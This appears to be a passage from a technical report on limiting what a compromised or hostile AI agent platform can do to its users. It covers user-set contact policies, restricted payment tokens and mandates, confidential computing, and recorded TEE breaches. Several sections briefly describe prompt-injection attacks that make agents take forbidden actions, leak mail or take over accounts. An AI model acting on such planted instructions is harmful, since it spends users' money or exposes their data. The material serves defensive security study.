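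Tran and colleagues' design is meant for companies and places the control plane inside the company's own trusted zone. If the company is the user and an outside supplier provides the agent, the checkpoint belongs to the user and can restrain the supplier's software. A private customer with a hosted agent has no such checkpoint, because the agent's requests go from the platform's data centre to her bank without crossing a network she controls. She would need an independent firm to run the sidecar, and her bank would have to refuse requests that bypassed it, so the limit would depend on the bank.

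Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent supplies some of the context the sidecar uses for its harder decisions. An attacker who controls the agent may therefore be able to cause the sidecar to allow something it should block. Once data has left the company, the sidecar can't control what an outside service does with it.

### User-set contact policies

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lets users decide who may contact their agents. It is meant for agents that run on people's own devices and deal with other people's agents. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents and a *contact policy* for each agent, which lists the other agents that may contact it and how many one-time keys each may have. For example, a user could allow her electricity company's billing agent five keys and all other agents none.

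1. The user creates a batch of one-time keys for her agent, signs the public half of each and uploads these to the Provider.
2. The electricity company's agent asks the Provider for contact. The Provider checks the user's policy and hands over one key.
3. The two agents use the key to agree on a shared secret. Her agent then issues an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
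4. The agents talk directly from then on, and her agent checks the token on every request.

The user's agent ties the token to the key of the company's agent, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. An intruder who hijacks the company's agent can keep using its token until the token expires or runs out of requests. The user can then block that agent from getting another.

SAGA added little delay in tests. Registering an agent, which happens once, took the Provider about 213 milliseconds, and most of the steps needed for each contact took one or two milliseconds. With the two agents and the Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds, or roughly 0.6%, to an expense-report task that otherwise took about 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the language models.

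Tokens that allow more requests make the system faster but less safe. An agent that makes *m* requests with tokens good for *Q* requests each has to contact the Provider ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉ times. For 100 requests, it contacts the Provider ten times if *Q* is 10 and twice if *Q* is 50. But in the second case, a hijacked agent could make 50 requests before it needed the Provider's permission again.

Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may be curious about who talks to whom. A malicious Provider could ignore the user's contact policy and give her agent's one-time keys to a thief's agent. Her agent would accept the connection, because it checks only that the key is genuine and that the Provider has registered the caller. The Provider could also keep admitting an agent she had blocked, or cut her own agent off by refusing to hand out its keys.

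A malicious Provider in SAGA couldn't forge one-time keys, because the user signs them. It also couldn't read the agents' direct conversations as long as an independent authority issued the identity certificates. In the prototype, the Provider also runs that authority, so a malicious Provider could probably impersonate other users' agents. A partial repair would be for the user's agent to keep its own copy of the contact policy and check every caller against it. SAGA's agents run on the user's device, so this would move the decision about who may contact the agent from the Provider to that device.

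Even then, a contact policy controls who may talk to the agent, not what the agent does as a result. If the electricity company's billing agent sent a bill for $1,800, SAGA would deliver it.

### A limit on the user's device

A device can enforce a spending limit if the agent can't pay without the device. Suppose the user's phone holds the only key that can authorise payments from her bill account. An app on the phone automatically signs payments to the electricity company, up to $200 a month, and asks her to approve any others. A compromised platform can send the app any number of requests, but can't make it sign a payment to a thief without her approval.

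The phone could also enforce one spending limit across several services. Her bank can't see what the agent spends from an account at another bank, but a phone that signs payments from both can add them up.

The disadvantages are mostly practical. The phone has to be on when a bill is due, and it must keep a reliable running total that survives a move to a new phone. Its software must come from someone other than the hostile operator. The limit also covers only payments that need the phone's key, so if the bank accepts a password instead and the agent knows it, the agent can bypass the limit.

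### Tokens that the agent can narrow but not widen

The bank sees every payment from the account, so it can better enforce a limit on total spending. It could give the user a token that carries her limits and require the agent to present it with each payment. In one design, the *macaroon*, any holder can add restrictions to the token but nobody can remove them.

It relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a message, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The bank keeps a secret key *K* and starts the token with

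sig(0) = HMAC(*K*, token number).

Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sig(*i* + 1) = HMAC(sig(*i*), restriction).

The user's phone receives the token from the bank and adds four restrictions before the platform sees it:

- sig(1) = HMAC(sig(0), "payments only")
- sig(2) = HMAC(sig(1), "payee: electricity company, customer 7731")
- sig(3) = HMAC(sig(2), "at most $200 per calendar month")
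- sig(4) = HMAC(sig(3), "valid until 28 February")

The phone gives the platform the token number, the text of the restrictions and sig(4), but keeps the earlier signatures secret. To pay an $80 bill, the agent sends these three items to the bank with the payment. The bank recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with sig(4). If they match, the bank checks that the payment meets every restriction.

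To have a helper pay only this bill, the agent can, without contacting the bank, add "at most $80, today only" to the token, compute sig(5) from sig(4) and give the helper the narrower token.

Suppose it tries to change $200 to $2,000. It would have to recompute the chain from that point, which requires sig(2), and it can't get sig(2) from sig(4). Adding the line "at most $2,000" doesn't help either, because the bank applies every restriction, including the original $200 limit.

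The bank has to keep one running total for the original token and every token derived from it. If it counted each token separately, the agent could derive two and spend $200 with each. The user must also add the restrictions where the platform can't watch, because a platform that saw sig(0) could keep it and ignore any restrictions added later.

A thief can use a stolen token from anywhere, within its limits. If he takes it on 1 December, he can make payments in three calendar months, up to $600 in total. All the money would go to the user's own account with the electricity company, so she would be without it for a while but could ask for a refund. The thief would also learn her customer number and her limit.

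How well the token protects her depends on its exact restrictions. If it named the electricity company but not her customer number, a thief who used the same company could pay his own bills with her money. If it had only the monthly cap, he could send himself the whole $600. Tying the token to a key that the agent holds, as SAGA does, would stop a thief who had copied only the token, but not one who controlled the platform, because he would also have the agent's key.

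The same technique could protect the user's mail. Her mail provider could accept a token that only allows reading messages from the electricity company. A compromised platform could then leak her electricity bills but couldn't read the rest of her mail, including password-reset messages like those that let Breckenridge and colleagues' agent take over an Amazon account. This could matter more to her than the spending limit, but it needs a mail provider that supports such tokens.

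### Signed payment mandates

This kind of token doesn't prove to anyone besides the bank what the user agreed to, because the bank knows *K* and could have made the token itself. A digital signature from the user's device is better evidence, since the bank couldn't have made it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called *mandates* to show merchants and payment companies what an agent may buy. Google published AP2 in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026.

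The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate.

| Mandate | What it authorises | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Buying a particular basket of goods at the price the merchant has signed | The merchant |
| Payment Mandate | Paying for that basket | The company that supplies the payment credential, the card network where one is involved, and the merchant's payment processor |

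Both mandates contain a digest of the merchant's signed offer, so an agent can't use a payment approved for one basket to buy another. If the user is present, she approves the final mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

If she is away, she approves *open* mandates in advance, which set out her conditions and name the agent's public key. An open mandate might allow one payment of up to $200 before the end of the month. When the bill arrives, the agent signs the final mandates with its own key, and the companies in the table check them against her conditions, so the platform can't simply edit the limit.

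The specification still relies on the agent to follow one rule, which forbids using the same open mandate for another purchase unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule and present the mandate to several merchants. Each merchant sees only its own sales, so the company that supplies the payment credential would have to notice the reuse.

Who signs for the user matters most against a hostile operator. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can carry AP2's mandates, allows two options. Under the first option in UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the platform signs with a key on its own server once the user has agreed. The standard forbids the platform to sign without her consent, but the merchant must trust that she gave it because it has no way to check. A hostile operator, or an intruder who can use the key, can therefore authorise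 any purchase.

Under the other option, the user's wallet signs with a key linked to a credential from her bank or card network. The merchant relies on that issuer instead of the platform, so the limit can hold against a hostile operator if the operator cannot access the wallet and the wallet accurately shows her what she is signing.

The roles can also overlap. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives examples in which the company behind the shopping agent also provides the approval screen or supplies the payment credential. If one company does all three, the user must again trust the platform. Breckenridge and colleagues similarly criticize earlier schemes for requiring human approval without specifying how it reaches the service.

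Signatures also can't protect a purchase that went wrong before anyone signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, rates eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying it, and demonstrates attacks covering all eight on a test system. For example, false product data or a manipulated message between agents can lead to a valid mandate for something the user didn't want.

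For bill paying, the most important gap concerns the payee. The specification calls for merchants and payment companies to check every condition in an open mandate, but *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that the specification leaves limits on the payee unenforced. If a user authorised "up to $200 to the electricity company", the $200 limit might hold while the money goes to someone else.

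On 28 July 2026, Lumar, a website-analysis company, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" and knew of no verified production use by a third party. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the FIDO2 security-key standard, and AP2's developers say that two of the alliance's working groups will continue standardising it. The initial version supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so it may not yet suit an electricity company that accepts only transfers.

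## Can a platform process a user's data without being able to read it?

A limit enforced at the bank caps what a compromised platform can spend, but the platform can still read every email that the agent opens. Ordinary encryption prevents someone who steals the platform's disks or taps its network connection from reading the mail. But the platform's software has to decrypt the mail in memory before the model can process it, and anyone who controls the machine at that point can copy it.

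*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing its cloud AI system, describes how users' data can leak by accident. A load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across servers, might record thousands of readable requests while staff trace a fault. A software update might log more than the previous version did. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage might also copy users' data. Outsiders generally can't check a company's promise not to keep such data.

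A platform can process a user's data without being able to read it, either by computing on the data while it stays encrypted or by decrypting it only inside hardware that the operator can't open.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) lets the platform do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If E(*x*) is the encrypted form of *x*, the platform can turn E(80) and E(45) into E(125) by adding or E(3600) by multiplying, and only the user has the key that decrypts the answer. A language model's computation is mostly addition and multiplication, so in principle a whole model can run this way. But each operation takes far more computation than it would on unencrypted numbers, and the model's other steps have to be approximated.

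*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) splits data between two or more organisations so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose two servers have to add bills of $80 and $45. The user's phone splits each amount into two random-looking numbers that add up to it when the thousands are dropped: 80 becomes 517 and 563, and 45 becomes 902 and 143. The first server receives 517 and 902 and adds them to get 419, again dropping the thousands. The second receives 563 and 143 and gets 706. The phone combines the two results in the same way to get 125. Neither server learns anything about the bills. Multiplication works too, but it requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. The protection fails if the servers pool their numbers.

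*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, puts the overhead of both methods at 100 to 10,000 times and describes them as impractical for interactive use of large models. At those rates, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take between three minutes and five and a half hours. An agent that needed 30 such answers for one task would take at least 100 minutes.

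With FHE, the platform also can't act on the model's output, because only the user can decrypt it. Her phone would have to decrypt each answer, make the payment or send the email, and encrypt the result for the next step. This would give her excellent control, but she would lose much of the benefit of an agent that works while her phone is off.

### Protected hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is much faster because the model works on readable data inside it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the rest of the machine can't access. Even the *hypervisor*, the software that a cloud company uses to divide one computer among several customers, can't access them. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

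TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects a chosen part of a program, which keeps the trusted computing base small but leaves too little room for a large model. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A company can move an existing agent into one of these *confidential virtual machines* with few changes, but the user must then trust everything inside it.

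None of these protects the graphics processors (GPUs) on which large models run. NVIDIA's H100 and some later GPUs have their own protected mode. The confidential virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data passing between them, and the GPU keeps it in a part of its memory that the operator can't read. According to Forough and colleagues, this reduced the number of requests a system could handle by only 4–8% in tests. Most of these tests used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the reduction for the largest models is less certain.

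A user's phone can't see what is inside a distant TEE, so it relies on *remote attestation*. The processor computes a *measurement*, a digest of the software it has loaded, and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer:

report = Sign(measurement, nonce, digest of public key).

The *nonce* is a random number that the phone has just generated, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The TEE created the public key together with a secret key that never leaves the TEE. Including the public key's digest in the report stops the operator from passing off its own key as the TEE's. If the report is valid, the phone can encrypt data to that key, and only the measured software will be able to decrypt it.

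Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. A program that sent every email to the operator would still produce a valid report. Someone has to inspect the program, and the phone needs the measurement of the version they inspected. Apple uses a public log for this.

### One request from phone to model and back

Suppose the user asks her phone which bills are due this week, and the phone needs a larger model than it can run itself. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the request goes like this:

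1. The phone asks Apple's load balancer for servers and receives a list of a few that are probably free. The load balancer knows which model the phone needs but not who is asking.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and compares the measurements with a public log of Apple's software releases. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection.
3. The phone encrypts her question and the relevant emails so that only the servers that passed these checks can open them.
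4. It attaches a single-use credential and sends the request through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The credential relies on a *blind signature*, which Apple gives without seeing what it signs, so it proves that the phone may use the service but doesn't identify it.
5. A server decrypts the request and runs the model. In a newer version of the system, the model runs on a protected NVIDIA GPU.
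6. The server encrypts the answer, returns it to the phone and deletes the user's data. It also creates new disk keys every time it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 make it hard to spy on a particular person. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and ten of them can read each request. An attacker who has secretly taken over one server can read about 1% of requests, but can't choose whose. To steer requests by internet address, the attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer.

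The log doesn't prevent Apple from releasing malicious software, but it makes it hard to do so secretly. Apple promises to publish each software version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A malicious version could run for weeks before anyone outside the company inspected it, but it would leave permanent evidence.

Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. If Apple were hostile, it could release an update that skipped the check and sent the data elsewhere. As with the encrypted messaging apps, the user has to hope that outside experts would notice.

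### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards | Deletion after each answer, new disk keys at each restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the promises, without relying on outside parts such as load balancers | Servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the decryption keys can't leave a secure chip |
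| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even during an outage | No remote login or debugging tools, and only pre-approved logs leave the server |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system | The relay, anonymous credentials, small groups of servers and hardware inspections |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run it | The public log, published software and research tools |

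According to the security company Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), Apple can meet the first requirement if its servers only answer requests, but not if they train models, because a trained model retains information from its training data.

In 2026 a researcher used Apple's tools for outside inspection to find a serious flaw in the software that sets up a server. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the flaw let an attacker write files with full system rights and redirect some of the server's operational data. In the published source code, a function that should have checked the configuration was empty. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. Public inspection worked as intended, but a phone would presumably have trusted a server with this flaw, because the server's measurement matched an official release.

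Apple says an outside auditor has also examined the controls on the system that prepares these servers for use. Users don't have to rely on that auditor alone, because other researchers can examine the published software.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that keeps the five requirements but replaces Apple's chips with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, at least two independent manufacturers must vouch for the software, so a thief who stole one manufacturer's root key could not fake the whole attestation. Apple still controls the software, and its devices reject any version it hasn't approved.

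InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this version was a preview and that Apple was still running its own servers alongside it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish a fuller security guide later in the year. A user's protection during the preview may therefore have been weaker than the five requirements would provide.

### Private AI Compute and Private Processing

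Google launched a similar system, *Private AI Compute*, in November 2025. Google promises that personal data is "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google". The system runs its Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The servers that handle a request attest to each other before they exchange data, and the first uses included timely suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones, according to TechInformed.

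Outsiders had less opportunity to check this system at launch than Apple's. Google's technical brief says that an external auditor validated the design and that outsiders will get more ways to verify it later. An audit of the design is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether a server is running the audited software today. Apple's phones check the server's software with each request.

Google is also moving toward keeping user data between requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory in September that will let an assistant remember things across a user's devices. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) also reports this. An agent needs such a memory, but it means that deleting data after each request no longer limits the damage if someone breaks in. The user's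 protection then depends, possibly for years, on who can obtain the keys to the stored data.

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced new Google hardware in November. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx as Google's first confidential TPU and says it relies on AMD processors for this protection. This suggests that Google's earlier TPUs depended more on the security of the systems around them. If Google adopts the new hardware for Private AI Compute, users could rely less on Google's staff and software.

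Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. WhatsApp's encryption prevents Meta's servers from reading messages, so they can't summarise a long group chat. With Private Processing, when a user asks for a summary, her phone checks the TEE's attestation against a record that a third party keeps, then sends the readable messages to the TEE, again through another company's relay. The feature is optional, which matters because it puts readable messages on Meta's machines for the first time. If a user turns it on, the privacy of those messages depends on the TEE as well as on WhatsApp's encryption.

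### Why agents are harder to protect

These systems began with single requests, such as summarising a recording. The phone sends the data in, the model answers, and everything can stay inside the TEE until the answer leaves. But the bill-paying agent has to log in to a mailbox, remember which bills it has paid and instruct a bank, and it may also ask another agent for help. Each of these steps sends data across the TEE's boundary.

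The agent's memory has to survive a restart, so the TEE encrypts it and stores it on the operator's disks. The operator can't read it but can replace it with an older copy. Suppose the agent records on 3 March that it has paid the electricity bill, and the operator then restores the copy from 2 March. The agent decrypts this copy without error, finds the bill unpaid and pays it again. To detect old copies and prevent such a *rollback*, the TEE needs a counter that the operator can't turn back.

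Credentials are easier to protect. The user's phone can check the TEE's attestation before sending it her mailbox token. The operator can't read the token inside the TEE, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it.

Tools usually run outside the TEE. The bank has to see the payment, and the search engine has to see the query. Even if the agent encrypts its connections, the operator can see which services it contacts, when and how often. For example, a series of connections to a cancer clinic's booking system can reveal a lot about the user.

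Attackers can also use an agent's tools to send out stolen data. A TEE would not have stopped EchoLeak, a 2025 attack, cited by Forough and colleagues, in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private information without any action by the user.

With several agents, the user also has to know whether to trust machines her phone has never checked. Her phone might verify agent A, which verifies agent B, which verifies a payment tool C. Whether she can rely on C depends on what A and B checked and whether they were allowed to decide for her. No current TEE has a built-in way to combine these checks. Even if all the checks succeed, they show only which software ran at each step, not whether "pay my electricity bill" still meant the same thing when it reached C.

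### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that tries to protect a whole agent. It puts the agents, the model, their memory and a reference monitor inside protected hardware, so a user can check all of them remotely.

Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that the AMD processor enforces. Giving each agent its own machine would be the simplest design, but such a machine took about 18 seconds to start in the Omega paper's tests, and one server can run only about 500 of them.

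- At the highest level, a small monitor sets the permissions for the other levels and records which software the machine loads when it starts.
- At the middle level, an orchestrator starts the agents, checks their actions and handles their connections. Other software at this level manages the GPU and the storage.
- The agents and the model run at the lowest level. They can't read the memory of the levels above or each other's memory, and they have no direct access to the network.

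Omega stores an agent's long-term memory in an encrypted log and numbers each entry with a trusted counter. In the electricity example, Omega would detect that the copy from 2 March was out of date.

#### Attestation in layers

A full check of everything that affects an agent's answer would be too slow to repeat for each request. Bodea and colleagues found that the check takes 8.3 seconds for the hardware and basic software, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent's code. Omega therefore checks these once and reuses the results. For each request, it measures only the user's input and policy and the agent's answer, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

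The final report combines the old and new measurements with a fresh nonce. It lets the user verify that an answer came from a particular model and agent, under the policy she sent. The researchers used Tamarin, the program that also checked Agent Step-Up's design, to prove that only a genuine Omega system can produce a valid report. The proof assumes the hardware's own attestation works.

#### Policies the operator can't change

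The orchestrator checks every call to a tool or another agent against a policy. In Omega's policy language, a rule for the bill-paying agent could look like this:

pay_bill :- endpointIs(bank) ∧ functionIs(pay) ∧ isInList(payee, my_payees) ∧ le(amount, 200) ∧ le(numCalls(pay), 1)

The policy allows one payment of at most $200 to a payee on the user's list. CaMeL and AgentKernel can enforce similar rules, but Omega also includes the orchestrator and the policy in the attestation. If the operator changed either, the measurements would change, and the user's device could refuse to send data.

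This helps only if the device knows which measurements to expect. Omega takes approved agents and models from a registry that the researchers assume is trustworthy. If a hostile operator ran the registry, the user could receive valid evidence about an agent designed to cheat her. A public log and independent inspection, as in Apple's system, would make this harder.

In tests with simulated tools, planted instructions led the agent to take a forbidden action about 98% of the time. With the policies on, none of these actions went through. But the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, so the tests show that Omega enforces a good policy but not whether users would write one. In one of the five types of attack, planted text increased the amount of a transfer, and the policy required the user to confirm it. She would need a trusted display to confirm safely.

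The attacks still disrupted the agents' work. The best of three models chose the correct action for 99% of tasks without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with Omega enforcing its policy. The improvement came from error messages, which sometimes led the model to try something else. A user's electricity bill could therefore remain unpaid even if the thief gets no money.

#### What the protection costs

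Omega's agents took 5–20% less time per step than agents in separate confidential virtual machines. They took 7% longer on average than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers, which are lighter but less isolated. Starting an agent took about a tenth of a second. Each policy check took 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time.

These figures come from a prototype that didn't yet have the privilege-level isolation or the verified start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the isolation would add at most 0.03% overhead, by timing a switch between levels and counting how often an agent would need one. The comparison also leaves out the time for attestation measurements. The overhead seems low enough for practical use, but the tests didn't establish how well the barrier between a hijacked agent and the orchestrator would hold.

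### Which goals do current designs meet?

Forough and colleagues rated seven systems, including Omega, on nine security goals. Three of them protect only a model that answers requests, and the other four deal with tools or communication between agents.

| Goal | Meaning | Systems that cover it directly | Systems that cover it partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | The operator can't read prompts and documents | 3 | 1 |
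| Model confidentiality | The operator can't copy the model or its hidden instructions | 3 | 1 |
| Execution integrity | The expected software runs without changes | 2 | 2 |
| Memory confidentiality | The operator can't read what the agent remembers | 1 | 4 |
| Tool-call integrity | The operator can't change the agent's requests to tools | 2 | 0 |
| Message authenticity | Messages come from the agent or tool they claim to come from | 2 | 2 |
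| Provenance | The user can trace what influenced a result | 2 | 2 |
| Freshness | The operator can't pass off old data or reports as current | 0 | 4 |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing and memory use don't reveal secrets | 0 | 3 |

Omega is the only system that covers all nine goals at least partly. It covers five directly and partly covers memory, provenance, freshness and side-channel resistance. The survey rates what each system's design includes, so a system can earn full marks for a goal without a test showing that it meets that goal. For example, Omega receives full marks for execution integrity even though its prototype ran without verified start-up.

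Memory is probably the most worrying gap for a user with a long-running agent. CAEC, the one system that addresses memory directly, lets agents share protected working memory on certain ARM processors. Protecting years of a person's mail and habits on a disk is a different problem. Agents often keep such records in a *vector store*, a database that finds past text by its meaning. The survey found that no deployed framework for protected hardware secured these stores.

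*MemTrust* (2026) proposes using TEEs for every part of a memory system, from storage to retrieval. It also disguises which records the agent looks up, because the pattern of lookups can reveal what a user is asking about even if the records are encrypted. Google announced its persistent memory four months after the survey.

Freshness matters for messages as well as memory. An operator who can replay an old message might make an agent act on a bill that the supplier has since corrected, or show the user last month's confirmation as proof of this month's payment. Omega's counter protects its own log, but the survey finds that it doesn't fully solve the problem when agents pass work along a chain. Omega's threat model also excludes side channels, which are one of several weaknesses in the hardware itself.

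Some threats fall outside all nine goals. If someone tampered with a model during training, the TEE will attest to the tampered version and run it unchanged. A hostile operator can also refuse to start the protected machine, slow it down or block its connection to the bank.

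## What can still go wrong inside protected hardware?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides a user's data from the company that owns the machine if the hardware works, the software inside has no serious flaw, and the user's phone is really connected to the TEE. Since 2025, researchers and at least one intruder have shown that none of these conditions is guaranteed. A hijacked agent can leak data even when all three hold.

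### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells access to AI models inside TEEs and tells customers that the hardware isolates their data from both the cloud company and the model provider. On 8 November 2026 an intruder got in without defeating that hardware. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on the company's servers, to run commands on one server and, from there, reach other parts of the company's systems.

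SGLang runs inside the TEE, so the intruder could have seen the requests the server was processing that day, including those sent in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users of Private Chat, which the company had already begun to retire. The intruder took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Two customers' access keys for the company's cloud service also appeared in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

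The 18 agents ran on an older system outside the TEE, so their loss is not evidence against protected hardware. The exposed requests are more troubling. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the hardware failed to keep out the machine's operator, as it is supposed to. But it can't distinguish a program working as intended from the same program under an intruder's control. As with the flaw in Apple's servers, a customer who checked the attestation would presumably have found nothing wrong.

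A TEE protects the code inside it from outside access, but it doesn't stop that code from reaching other systems, which is what a sandbox is for. The intruder started inside the TEE and moved out into the rest of the company's systems, so a platform that puts agents in TEEs still needs sandboxes and narrow credentials.

NEAR AI cancelled all sessions and administrator credentials, and fixed the flaw on every server that runs models. It says it now examines the software inside the TEE and the services around it as strictly as the TEE itself. It also contacted the users whose account details or agents it knew the intruder had accessed. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that the company had not said whether it had contacted people whose requests passed through the affected server. The company also had not said whether those people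 included users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs some chats in a NEAR AI TEE. They may be hard to identify, because a service that keeps no readable record of requests has little evidence of what an intruder saw.

### What the measurement leaves out

An audit can find such flaws before an attacker does. The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises messages inside TEEs, before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Four of the issues show how a phone could have received a valid attestation report without the protection it seemed to promise:

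- The system loaded some settings after the processor had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have used them to run hostile code that recorded every message.
- The measurement didn't cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables, so a malicious host could have used false ones to read messages and keys from protected memory.
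- The system believed the processor's own claim about which security patches it had, so a vulnerable processor could have passed as an up-to-date one.
- The report contained no fresh random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, then impersonated it indefinitely from anywhere in the world.

Meta fixed all four before launch. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight unfixed, which were low-severity or informational.

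Trail of Bits concludes that these were faults in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. A user can't tell from a valid report which companies have made them, so she depends on someone competent having checked the implementation.

### Attackers who can touch the server

Someone with physical access to a server can attack its memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes three such attacks. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on processors that use DDR4, an older type of memory. The later TEE.fail attack works on the newer DDR5 and defeats the latest protections from Intel (TDX), AMD (SEV-SNP) and NVIDIA (Confidential Compute).

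TEE.fail requires low-cost equipment, about three minutes of physical access to the machine, and control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A remote attacker is unlikely to have all of these. The company that runs the data centre already has them, and one of its technicians or a government that can compel it might get them.

The problem is hard to fix because modern servers have so much memory. According to a passage a reader quoted under Schneier's post, early TEEs protected at most 256 megabytes, so they could use strong encryption that scrambles the same data differently each time. Server TEEs often have to encrypt terabytes, and that method would slow them down too much, so they use a weaker one that can turn identical data into identical scrambled blocks. Someone watching the memory can notice the repeats. If a certain block reappears whenever the agent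 opens a hospital's emails, for example, the observer learns something about the agent's activity without decrypting anything.

Sources disagree about whether these attacks count as failures of the product. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks. Schneier responds to this kind of defence by saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader of his post argued that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting physical attacks requires the anti-tamper mechanisms found in specialised security hardware.

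The reader's view is reasonable for a user who fears an intruder on the internet. But many companies advertise TEEs as protection from the operator, who has physical access to the hardware.

A physical attack might also work from outside the data centre. If a phone accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, an attacker could buy a processor, try to extract its signing key, and use it to sign reports for a fake server. After the audit, Meta restricted which processors its system trusts and published the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. An outsider would then have to attack one of those machines, though Meta's own staff can still reach them.

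### Timing and message size

Some leaks require neither a software flaw nor access to the server. Encryption hides a message's contents, but an observer on the network can usually see its length and timing.

A language model produces its answer in *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Suppose a user asks, "Does the clinic's letter say my test was positive?" If encryption adds 30 bytes to each message, "Yes" takes 33 bytes and "No" takes 32. Anyone watching the connection can learn her result without breaking the encryption. A longer answer produces a sequence of message lengths and pauses, which an attacker could compare with those typical of known topics.

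The service could pad every message to 256 bytes, which would hide the difference but send about eight times as much data. It could also send the whole answer at once, which would hide the individual tokens, but the user would wait longer and an observer could still estimate the answer's total length.

The operator can observe much more than someone on the network. According to Forough and colleagues, this includes signals from the processor's cache, traffic to its memory, and its requests for memory that isn't loaded. They list leakage during token-by-token generation among six open problems for protected agents. Such leaks can expose keys as well as answers. In WhatsApp's original design, an attacker who got one connection's keys this way could have kept impersonating the TEE, because the system accepted old attestation reports.

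### Trust in chip makers and software signers

With a TEE, the user relies less on the operator but more on other companies. The chip maker decides which hardware passes as genuine and when a vulnerable processor should stop passing. The blog Unmitigated Risk notes that, in 2022, vulnerable platforms still had "trusted" status months after their flaws were disclosed.

Hardware makers also withdraw products. Intel dropped SGX, its oldest TEE, from consumer processors in 2021, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will phase it out of server processors too, in favour of TDX. TDX encloses much more software than SGX, so users of a service that switches may have to trust much more code, for reasons unrelated to their security.

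Even if the hardware is sound, the phone must confirm that it is talking to the machine it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on *diversion attacks*, in which the phone verifies a genuine TEE but then encrypts its data to a different, compromised machine. This is possible because attestation shows which software is running but not where.

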